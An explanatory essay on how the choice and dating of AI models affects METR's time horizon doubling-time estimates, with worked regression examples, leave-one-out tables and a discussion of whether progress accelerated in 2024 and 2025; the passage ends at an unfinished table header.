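# How the choice and dating of AI models affects the time horizon trend

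## How the trend is fitted, and where models and dates enter

The time horizon trend measures how fast AI systems are improving at software work. It plots the length of task each AI model can complete against the model's date, for a series of models beginning with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The length of a task is the time a skilled human needs for it. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and the slope of the regression line gives the doubling time, which is the time in which task length doubles. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the chart in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's latest round of measurements in November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,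 note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped the campaign for a slowdown of AI development.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025. For models from 2024 onward, METR's January 2026 re-measurement found a doubling time of 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days with a larger set. The difference matters for extrapolation, because over two years a 207-day doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 11, while a 109-day doubling time multiplies it by about 100. The long-run trend is fitted to roughly ten to twenty models and the recent one to even fewer, so leaving out a single model or changing its date could shift either rate.

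### From test runs to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the harder ones, writing custom code for graphics processors to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. When it has no usable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite.

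An AI agent, meaning a model plus the software that lets it run commands, then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted for each agent. h is the agent's 50% **time horizon**, the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which its predicted probability of success is one half. β sets how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer. For example, an invented agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50%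 horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI runs, which is usually much less than the time a human would take. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

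METR (2026) points out, in a March note on its modelling assumptions, that this first step fits each model separately, so adding or removing one doesn't change the horizons of the others. In some variants, including Nguyen and Fithian's baseline, all models share one β, so their horizons depend slightly on each other. Nguyen and Fithian stress that dates play no part in this step and enter only when someone plots the results.

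### From time horizons to a doubling time

The second step is an ordinary straight-line fit. Write each horizon as a power of two, so that one extra unit means one doubling, and fit

log2(horizon) = a + b × date

by ordinary least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. A slope of 0.25 doublings per month gives a doubling time of four months.

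Four invented models are enough to show how this works.

| Model | Date (month) | Time horizon | log2 of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 minute | 0 |
| B | 12 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| C | 24 | 8 minutes | 3 |
| D | 36 | 64 minutes | 6 |

The least-squares line has a slope of 1/6, so the doubling time is 6.0 months. Each model lies half a doubling from this line, a factor of about 1.4 in minutes, with A and D above it and B and C below it.

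A line like this treats every doubling as equal, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that for METR's tasks. In their analysis, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their objection concerns the vertical axis and applies whichever models are chosen. The choices below concern which models are plotted and what dates they are given.

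### Three choices that move the slope

Analysts fit the trend line only to *frontier models*, those among the most capable at their release, but each analysis has to set its own rule for which models qualify. The most common rule admits only *record-setting models*. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines these as models that scored strictly higher than all previous releases. It labels them "SOTA on release", where SOTA stands for "state of the art", and describes the rule as the default in earlier work by both Epoch AI and METR.

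Suppose a fifth model, E, comes out in month 30 with a horizon of 4 minutes. Model C has already reached 8 minutes, so E doesn't set a record and stays out of the fit, leaving the doubling time at 6.0 months. An analyst who defines the frontier more loosely and includes E because a leading company made it gets 7.25 months from the same measurements.

Anyone can apply the record rule mechanically, but it relies on measured scores, which are imprecise. In METR's January 2026 estimates, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes (95% interval 74 to 201), and GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (95% interval 117 to 480). The overlap between these intervals exaggerates the doubt about which model is better, since both faced the same tasks. Still, when two models are close, which one counts as a record can depend on which tasks happen to be in the set.

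Removing a model can change the trend more than adding one. The *leave-one-out test* refits the line with each model missing in turn. The doubling time is 6.2 months without B and 5.8 without C, but it falls to 4.8 without A and rises to 8.0 without D. All four models were equally far from the original line, so the difference comes entirely from their dates. In the least-squares formula, each model's effect on the slope is proportional to the distance between its date and the average date, here month 18. Statisticians call this *leverage*. The oldest and newest models have the most leverage, and a model at the average date has no effect on the slope.

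A model's *release date* is the day the developer makes it public. Kwa and colleagues instead used the day of the first public announcement. Either date can fall months after the *training completion date*, the day the developer finished training the model. Companies often don't disclose that date. The *release lag* is the time between training completion and release.

If every model had the same lag, the choice would not change the slope. Shifting all four points three months earlier leaves the doubling time at 6.0 months. Unequal lags do change the slope. Moving only D three months earlier, to month 33, lowers the doubling time to 5.7 months, while the same shift for B raises it to 6.1. The model at the end of the series again has the larger effect.

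A model's release date can also determine whether it appears on the chart. A model with a 16-minute horizon sets a record if it comes out in month 30, but not if its developer holds it back until month 37, after D. In that case, the record rule excludes it.

An analyst who wants the recent rate of progress leaves out the older models, and the result depends on where the window starts. The doubling time is 6.0 months with all four models, 4.8 months from month 12 onward, and 4.0 months from month 24 onward. Progress may be accelerating, but measurement errors that differ from model to model could also produce the whole apparent speedup. The models miss a constant six-month trend by a factor of only 1.4, while METR's March note gives the usual uncertainty in a real model's horizon as about a factor of two in each direction. A shorter window also leaves fewer models, so each has more influence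 on the slope. The 4.0-month figure comes from only two models, and a line fits any two points perfectly.

### What the error bars cover

Kwa and colleagues gave their 207-day doubling time a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They computed it with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the existing data. METR's tasks come in families of similar tasks. The bootstrap draws families at random with replacement, so one family may appear twice and another not at all, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. Each redraw produces new horizons and a new trend line. The interval comes from the middle 95% of the slopes across 10,000 redraws.

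That measures how far the doubling time might have moved if METR had written different tasks. It moves less than one might expect from the uncertainty about any single model, because many errors are common to all the models. An unusually easy set of tasks, for example, raises every horizon. If all four invented horizons double, each point rises by one unit and the slope is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern for errors in the human task times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried.

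Errors specific to one model distort the trend more than errors shared by all models, especially when that model is at the end of the series. METR found in its March note that using other reasonable curves in the first step would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Lowering only model D's horizon by 35% increases the doubling time in the example from 6.0 to 6.6 months.

The list of models and their dates, however, stay fixed in all 10,000 redraws. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that the slope would stay about the same if one model were removed. Testing that requires redrawing the models themselves, which for a list of twelve means picking twelve at random with replacement and refitting the trend. Any given model is missing from about 35% of such redraws, so the spread of slopes reflects how much the trend depends on each model. In the four-model example, the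 possible results run from 4 months, when only C and D are drawn, to 12 months, when only A and B are drawn. Kwa and colleagues did redraw models in a separate sensitivity analysis of when the trend would reach a horizon of one working month, but the 166-to-240-day interval does not include that redraw.

Redrawing the models addresses only part of the problem. It treats them as independent draws from a larger pool, a doubtful assumption when several come from the same company and build on one another. It also keeps the dates the analyst assigned and cannot add models that the selection rule excluded or that METR never measured. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. In 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

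## The 2019–2025 fit and its oldest models

METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time has stayed close to seven months through successive versions of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The first version gave 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, based on 11 frontier models from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The revised version gives 207 days and covers 12 frontier models and 4 near-frontier ones, including o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The paper appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

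The line fits the points closely, with a reported R² of at least 0.96. R² is the share of the variation in the models' log horizons that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 would put every model on the line. The required success rate hardly affects the doubling time. In the first version, 80% horizons doubled every 213 days and 50% horizons every 212. Changing the weight given to each task or the type of regression also made little difference. However, none of these checks changed the list of models.

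Kwa and colleagues added the oldest models on that list because they needed a longer series. In exploratory work, they had measured nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks of about a minute or longer. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet included, the estimated doubling time was about six months, but the error bars were very wide, partly because only two of the models dated from 2023. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The researchers judged that no extrapolation from such data would be robust.

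That required new tasks, since models from before 2023 scored zero on all the existing ones. The team wrote 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. They wrote these before seeing any AI attempts, so they could not have tuned the tasks to produce a straight line. The new tasks allowed the team to plot GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, though it used close substitutes for the last two and plotted them at the original models' dates.

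Using only the longer tasks and the models from 2023 to 2025 gives a doubling time of 191 days, about 10% below the 212 days for the whole period. This agreement is reassuring, but the shorter trend has very wide error bars and would have agreed with many other long-run figures too.

### Where the weight comes from

The web page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's release dates and horizons from the original task suite. Twelve of the models released up to April 2025 set a new record. A least-squares line through these twelve has a doubling time of 207.5 days and an R² of 0.98, using the 94 minutes that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists as the original estimate for o3. The paper's later abstract gives o3 around 110 minutes, which would change the doubling time by only a day. The slope is close enough to the published one that all the refits below start from these twelve points.

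Nine of the twelve models came out in the 25 months from March 2023 to April 2025. The other three, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, came out over the four years before that. The average release date is in mid-July 2023. GPT-2 came out 4.4 years before that average, and o3, the latest model, came out less than two years after it.

The precision of a fitted slope depends on the squares of these distances, so the imbalance is larger than it looks. GPT-2 accounts for 45% of the sum of squares and GPT-3 for another 23%. GPT-3.5 adds only 4% because it is much closer to the average date. The nine later models account for the remaining 28%. Without the three oldest models, the standard error of the slope (its typical statistical error, if the models' deviations from the line are independent) would rise from about 5% to about 14%.

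The long time span also explains much of the high R². For the nine later models alone, R² drops to 0.88 because there is less growth to compare the errors with. The typical model is off the line by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 in both fits.

A high R² also does not establish that growth follows a straight line on the logarithmic chart. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve, which is straight on that chart, fit far better than a linear or hyperbolic one. They avoided more flexible curves because these would likely overfit with so few models. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's January 2026 data, four differently shaped curves fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

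### Removing one model at a time

Running the leave-one-out test doesn't require a new regression for each model. A standard formula gives the answer from the full fit. Removing model i lowers the slope by

(t_i − t̄) · e_i / [(1 − h_i) · S_tt]

If the result is negative, the slope rises and the doubling time gets shorter. The symbols mean the following:

- t_i is the model's date and t̄ is the average date of all the models, so t_i − t̄ is the distance between them in days.
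- e_i is the *residual*, the model's height above the full line (or below it, if negative), measured in doublings.
- S_tt is the spread of the dates: the sum of (t − t̄)² over all the models. For these twelve it is about 5.79 million.
- h_i is the leverage, which equals 1/n + (t_i − t̄)² / S_tt for n models. A model at the average date of twelve has a leverage of 1/12, or 0.083. No model can have a leverage above 1, and the twelve values always add up to 2.

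GPT-2 came out 1,614 days before the average date and lies 0.475 doublings above the line. Its leverage is 0.533. The formula gives −1,614 × 0.475 / (0.467 × 5.79 million), or about −0.00028 doublings per day. GPT-2 raises the early end of the line and makes it flatter, so removing it increases the slope from 0.00482 to 0.00510 doublings per day and shortens the doubling time from 207.5 to 196 days.

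GPT-4, from March 2023, has a similar residual of 0.377 doublings, but it came out only 125 days before the average date and has a leverage of 0.086. The formula gives about −0.000009, so the doubling time changes by less than half a day.

A high-leverage model pulls the fitted line toward itself, which shrinks its own residual, and the term 1 − h_i corrects for this. In the full fit, GPT-2 is off the trend by a factor of only 1.4, but a line fitted to the other eleven models predicts a horizon of 1.2 seconds for GPT-2, half of the 2.4 seconds that METR measured.

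| Model left out | Release date | Time horizon | Residual (doublings) | Leverage | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2.4 s | +0.47 | 0.53 | 196.0 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 s | +0.11 | 0.31 | 206.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 s | −1.03 | 0.12 | 211.9 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | +0.38 | 0.09 | 207.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | −0.11 | 0.09 | 207.4 |
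| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | −0.91 | 0.10 | 205.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 19 min | −0.07 | 0.10 | 207.3 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22 min | −0.24 | 0.11 | 206.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 30 min | 0.00 | 0.12 | 207.5 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41 min | +0.26 | 0.13 | 208.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min | +0.32 | 0.14 | 209.2 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min | +0.82 | 0.15 | 212.2 |

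METR's long-run slope depends little on any single model. Whichever one is removed, the doubling time stays between 196 and 213 days, a much narrower range than the published interval of 166 to 240. GPT-4o is almost twice as far from the trend line as GPT-2, but removing it changes the doubling time by only two days. Removing o3 gives 212 days, the same as in the first version of the paper, which came out before o3 did.

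Loosening the rule for what counts as frontier makes little difference in the middle of the series. The first version included Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, with a horizon of 6.4 minutes. GPT-4 Turbo had reached 8.5 minutes four months earlier, so Claude 3 Opus set no record. Adding it to the twelve models lengthens the doubling time from 207.5 to 209 days.

### Removing models together

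In the table, removing GPT-3 alone changes the doubling time by only about a day, although GPT-3 has the second-highest leverage. Removing GPT-2 alone shortens the doubling time by 11 days, but removing both models shortens it by 34 days, to 174 days.

Removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 together has such a large effect because either one alone is enough to hold up the left end of the line. Testing the models one at a time therefore hides their combined effect, which statisticians call *masking*. A line through the ten later models predicts a horizon of about half a second for GPT-2 and about 3 seconds for GPT-3, but METR's measurements are five and three times longer, respectively.

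Removing GPT-3.5 as well raises the doubling time back to 189 days. GPT-3.5 has a leverage of only 0.12 when all twelve models are in the fit. Once GPT-2 and GPT-3 are gone, it is the only model from before 2023, and its leverage rises to 0.62, higher than GPT-2's in the full set. GPT-3.5 did worse than the later trend would predict, so it pulls the left end of the line down and makes the line steeper. A model's influence on the slope therefore depends partly on which other models are in the fit.

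The long-run slope therefore depends on a balance among three old models, two of which make growth look slower and one of which makes it look faster. Starting the series with GPT-3.5 gives a doubling time of 174 days, starting with GPT-4 gives 189, and starting with GPT-2 gives 207.5. All three figures lie inside METR's interval, and all are much longer than the doubling times of about three months from recent models alone.

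Removing models at random can also reveal such groups, but it is a poor way to find one influential pair. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so deleting two at random would remove GPT-2 and GPT-3 together only once in 66 tries on average. Most other pairs hardly change the slope, and an average over all of them would hide the one that does. Random deletion is better suited to the question in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post that deleted a random 20% of the record-setting models a few thousand times to see whether a bent line kept fitting better than a straight one.

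### The short tasks behind the three oldest models

GPT-2 can take in only a small amount of text at once, which made it incompatible with METR's agent software. Kwa and colleagues therefore never ran it on the longer tasks and entered a score of zero for all of them. They argued this was reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero on those tasks. Removing the assumed zeros had a negligible effect on all their later results.

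The logistic curve would predict this. With a horizon of 2.4 seconds and a β of 1, GPT-2 would have a success rate of about 4% on one-minute tasks and less than 0.1% on one-hour tasks, so recording failures on those tasks adds little to the evidence from the short tasks. The check settles whether the zeros distort the trend, but it leaves GPT-2 in the fit, where it has the highest leverage of any model.

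GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds is uncertain. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can get right 25% of the time by guessing, while the logistic curve assumes that success falls toward zero as tasks get harder. Kwa and colleagues write that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change their results. Still, the doubling time is more sensitive to an error in GPT-2's horizon than in any other model's. If GPT-2's true horizon were 1.2 seconds, the doubling time would be 196 days, and if it were 4.8 seconds, 220 days. The same factor-of-two error in GPT-4 Turbo's horizon would change the doubling time by less than a day.

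A more serious possibility is that the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 share an error. All three come from the same 66 tasks, and METR timed people differently on those tasks than on the longer ones. Its own employees did the short tasks in a custom web app, where the clock stopped as soon as they chose an answer. The times deliberately exclude the work of learning the context. For the longer tasks, METR mostly timed outside professionals working in the same computing environment as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues also note that the models' success rates jump at the one-minute mark, where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

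If the human times for the short tasks were too low by a factor of two relative to those for the longer tasks, correcting them would double the horizons of the three oldest models. The later models' horizons would stay roughly the same, since they depend mainly on longer tasks, and the doubling time would rise to 235 days. If the short times were instead too high by the same factor, correcting them would lower the doubling time to 186 days. An error that changed all twelve models' horizons by the same factor would not affect the doubling time.

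A leave-one-out test can't detect this either, because removing any one model leaves at least two of the three with the same error. METR's bootstrap covers only part of the problem. It accounts for an unlucky choice of tasks by resampling the task families, five of which make up the short tasks, but it doesn't change the timing method.

The doubling time can also be estimated without the short tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 191 days using the longer tasks and later models, close to the 189 days found by dropping the three oldest models. The two estimates share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other. But they show that the short tasks didn't create the exponential trend, and that relying on them lengthened the estimated doubling time by about 10%.

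### From the slope to the date of one-month tasks

Kwa and colleagues used the trend to forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. This forecast depends far more on the trend's slope than on the exact horizon of any recent model. In their example, o1's horizon of 39 minutes is about eight doublings short of a working month, so reaching it would take about 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years.

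A sensitivity figure shows how much different kinds of uncertainty move this date. Each row summarizes 10,000 random changes to the data. One row comes from redrawing the tasks, another from redrawing the runs, and others from varying the human times or the statistical settings. The row labelled "Bootstrap (models)" comes from redrawing the list of models. Each box covers the middle half of the resulting dates, and the whiskers extend from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

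Together, these sources of uncertainty gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031 in the first version, with a central estimate of late 2029. The paper attributes most of that width to the tasks and the runs, and less to the choice of models. METR's later *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) similarly identifies the selection of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choices analysts make.

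The twelve published horizons give a sense of how large the effect of the models is:

| Models left out | Doubling time | Forecast for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 207.5 days | End of July 2029 |
| GPT-2 | 196 days | April 2029 |
| o3 | 212 days | October 2029 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 174 days | End of September 2028 |
| GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 189 days | February 2029 |

Removing any single model gives a date between April and October 2029. A *jackknife*, which estimates a standard error from the scatter of these leave-one-out results, gives an 80% range of roughly 11 months from the choice of models alone. That is less than half the width of the combined interval, which is consistent with the paper's statement that tasks and runs account for most of the uncertainty.

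With twelve models, about 11% of redraws of the models contain neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3, and about 3% contain none of the three oldest. Many of the redraws without GPT-2 and GPT-3 would produce unusually early dates. The figure's whisker stops at the 10th percentile and the plot omits anything beyond it, so a reader who looks only at the box and whiskers could miss most of these cases.

Removing both GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the fit moves the forecast date of 2029 by ten months, which is tolerable for a forecast that reaches more than four years past the last model in the fit. The larger risk is that the future rate differs from the average rate since 2019, which depends on the most recent models rather than the oldest.

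### The leave-one-out table in *Think Fast*

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, applies the leave-one-out test to a related trend, the time horizons of models that have to answer without written reasoning. Dropping GPT-3.5 lengthens the doubling time substantially and widens the error bars, but *Think Fast* still concludes that its result is robust.

The conclusion is fair for the claim that horizons without written reasoning have been growing exponentially, since the fit still gives a doubling time after GPT-3.5 is removed. It is much less convincing for the speed of that growth. If removing one early model changes the doubling time substantially, the estimate depends on how well the researchers measured that model and on the date they gave it.

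The cause is probably the narrower spread of dates. The standard error of a slope grows as that spread shrinks, so a model whose removal widens the error bars a lot was probably supplying much of it. METR's data show the same pattern when GPT-3.5 is the oldest model in the fit. Dropping it then lengthens the doubling time from 174 to 189 days and raises the standard error from 8% to 14%. When the fit also includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, dropping GPT-3.5 lengthens the doubling time by only four days.

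The small changes in a leave-one-out table are also weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Removing GPT-3 alone from METR's data shifts the doubling time by about a day, but removing it together with one other model shifts it by 34 days. Showing that the trend's speed is robust would also require removing the earliest models in twos and threes, starting with those that lie on the same side of the later trend.

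## The claim that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025

The suggestion of a speedup came from Kwa and colleagues, who wrote in the March 2025 abstract of their paper on the seven-month trend that growth "may have accelerated in 2024". In the revised version of the paper, the long-run trend reaches a horizon of one working month around the middle of 2029. If the 2024–2025 trend continues instead, their forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching that horizon in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in the recent trend because it covered only seven frontier models. The estimate in the first version used only six, and the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* later called it speculative for that reason.

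### A rate from five to seven models

In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues found a recent doubling time of about three months. The first version of their paper gave 104 days and the revised version 143, although both describe the sample only as 2024 models. Starting the window in 2023 and excluding the shortest tasks gives a longer doubling time, 191 days in the first version and 172 in the revised one.

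Including or leaving out GPT-4o can change the doubling time by as much as the difference between 104 and 143 days. Five of the twelve record-setting models up to o3 are from 2024, and a line through those five has a doubling time of about 111 days. Without GPT-4o, it is about 150 days. OpenAI released GPT-4o six months after GPT-4 Turbo, but its horizon was only 8% longer. A trend that starts with GPT-4o therefore starts at a low point, and some of the growth that follows is a recovery from a slow half-year.

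Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 brings the set to seven models and gives a doubling time of about 114 days. Leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 105 and 128 days, so no single model explains why it is shorter than the long-run 207 days. GPT-4o and o3, the first and last of the seven, most strongly support faster growth. Removing both lengthens the doubling time to 147 days, which is still shorter than the long-run figure, but five models over eight months are weak evidence for a trend.

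Kwa and colleagues found an even shorter doubling time, about 70 days, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from open-source projects. They used six models, from GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to o1 in December 2024. On METR's own tasks, the same six models have a doubling time of about 155 days, so the difference comes from the benchmark, not the choice of models.

The likely cause is the estimated task times. SWE-bench's annotators estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need to fix each issue. METR's contractors tried four issues from the "under 15 minutes" category and took 33 minutes on average. If the estimates for easy issues are too short, weak models' horizons are too short as well, because easy issues are most of what those models can solve. The trend line then starts too low and rises too steeply.

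The release of o3 in April 2025 strengthened the case for a speedup. The revised paper reports that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work, so it depends on what the test counts as chance. A line through the other eleven record-setting models predicts a horizon of 48 minutes for o3, about half of the 94 minutes that METR measured. Given how widely those models scatter around their line, a gap that large has a p-value of about 0.12. The published value is much smaller, which suggests that the test allows for errors in measuring o3 but not for the usual scatter of models around the trend. A year earlier, GPT-4o was slightly further below the long-run line than o3 was above it, and no slowdown followed.

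### Testing for a bend in the trend

Kwa and colleagues recommended a *change-point test* if growth continued to exceed its 2019–2023 rate. Such a test compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

log2(horizon) = a + b × date + c × max(0, date − k)

The bend is at date k, and the slope is b before that date and b + c after it. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since setting c to zero gives the straight line. The test therefore checks whether the bent line fits better by more than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if the true trend were straight.

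The twelve record-setting models up to o3 give these results for four possible dates:

| Date of the bend | Doubling time before (days) | Doubling time after (days) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 (GPT-3.5) | 272 | 175 | 0.04 |
| January 2024 | 231 | 143 | 0.06 |
| May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 227 | 122 | 0.02 |
| September 2024 (o1-preview) | 220 | 100 | 0.03 |

All four bends improve the fit noticeably, but it is unclear from the models when growth changed or by how much. A bend in March 2022 fits slightly better than one at the start of 2024, partly because GPT-3.5 had an unusually short horizon for its date. That would put the speedup two and a half years before o1-preview, OpenAI's first *reasoning model* (a model that works through a problem at length before answering).

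The p-values are also too low, because each is valid only if the analyst picked that date before looking at the data. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a bend more likely to appear by chance. The May 2024 result also depends heavily on o3, because without that model its p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.1.

Seven models within eleven months give the test little *power*, meaning that it often misses a real change. If the doubling time had fallen from 210 days to 140 at the start of 2024, and models scattered around the trend as much as these twelve do, the test would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about four times in ten. It would detect a larger fall, to 105 days, more than nine times in ten.

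The main obstacle to testing this claim is that the period is short. Over the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, a 210-day trend produces 1.6 doublings and a 140-day trend produces 2.4. That difference of 0.8 doublings is no larger than either model's distance from the long-run trend line. More releases within the same eleven months would help a little, but a longer period would help much more. When Epoch AI later ran its own test for acceleration, it had more than another year of models to use.

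### Comparison with other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared the time horizon trend on METR's own tasks with trends on other benchmarks. It estimated each model's horizon from published scores on nine benchmarks, then kept only the record-setting models. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were doubling every two to six months. The doubling time on METR's own tasks, about four months since 2024, was in the middle of that range. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR concluded that its four-month figure was probably not an outlier.

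The comparison makes it less likely that some quirk of METR's tasks produced the fast growth of 2024. It is weaker evidence that growth was slower before 2024, because showing that requires comparable scores from earlier years, and some of the benchmarks' series are short. The series for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, begins with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

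Claude 3 Haiku was also the smallest model in its family. METR notes that Claude 3 Opus, the largest, would plausibly have done much better, but the leaderboard didn't include it. Starting with the weaker model puts the first point too low and makes growth look faster. METR found a similar problem with mathematics contest scores. Horizons grew faster in a rough dataset than in a more complete one, probably because the rough one lacked models from early 2024.

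Agreement among benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many models appear on several of them. If a few unusually strong models happened to come out close together, growth would speed up on all of these benchmarks at once. METR adds that people may tend to create benchmarks in areas where they expect rapid progress, which would leave slower areas out of the comparison.

### Yearly rates after GPT-5

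After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). By this measure, progress in 2025 was around 50% faster than the historical rate.

Greenblatt nevertheless became less confident that AI would soon automate AI research. At the start of the year, he had thought much faster progress was plausible, perhaps enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by August. He also pointed out that the data would fit a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the historical rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which is between the historical doubling time and the one for 2025.

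Greenblatt doesn't list the models behind his yearly figures. He says only, in a footnote, that he used public release dates, which puts o3 in 2025. Calculating the doubling time from just two models gives results close to both of his recent figures. From GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the doubling time is about 180 days. From o1 to GPT-5, it is about 134 days, using the 39-minute horizon for o1 from the first version of METR's paper.

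The choice of date for o3 matters a great deal here. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that OpenAI had already demonstrated o3 in December 2024, with benchmark results far better than people expected, and that the rollout took much longer. If o3 counts from the day of that demonstration, December 20, its large gain moves from 2025 into 2024:

| Date used for o3 | GPT-4 Turbo to the last model of 2024 (days per doubling) | Last model of 2024 to GPT-5 (days per doubling) |
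|---|---|---|
| Public release, April 2025 | 180 | 134 |
| Demonstration, December 2024 | 118 | 415 |

Progress sped up in 2025 if o3 is dated by its release, but if it is dated by its demonstration, progress was very fast in 2024 and then slowed sharply. The second row probably exaggerates the slowdown, because METR measured the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, and the system demonstrated in December may have performed differently on METR's tasks. Still, when a yearly rate is based on fewer than two doublings, moving one model's date from one year to the next can change the rate completely.

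The seven-month figure also remained in use. In late September 2025, David Rein, a co-author of METR's paper, cited it in Filan's podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He worked backward from a current horizon of about two hours and estimated 30 minutes for spring 2024 and 15 minutes for the middle of 2023. METR's best measured horizons at those times were about 9 and 5 minutes, so measured growth over the previous two years was much faster than the seven-month rate implied.

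### Four models and two starting points

Four releases from 2025 show how much the apparent rate of progress depends on the starting model. On its original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released February 24), 94 minutes for o3 (April 16), 138 minutes for GPT-5 (August 7) and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24).

GPT-5 came out 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon 1.30 doublings longer, which gives 126 days per doubling. It came out 113 days after o3 with a horizon 0.55 doublings longer, which gives 204 days per doubling. The table also includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 173 minutes, which came out on November 19, five days before Claude Opus 4.5. All six rates are simple calculations from METR's horizons, not METR's own estimates.

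| Starting model | To GPT-5 (days) | To GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (days) | To Claude Opus 4.5 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
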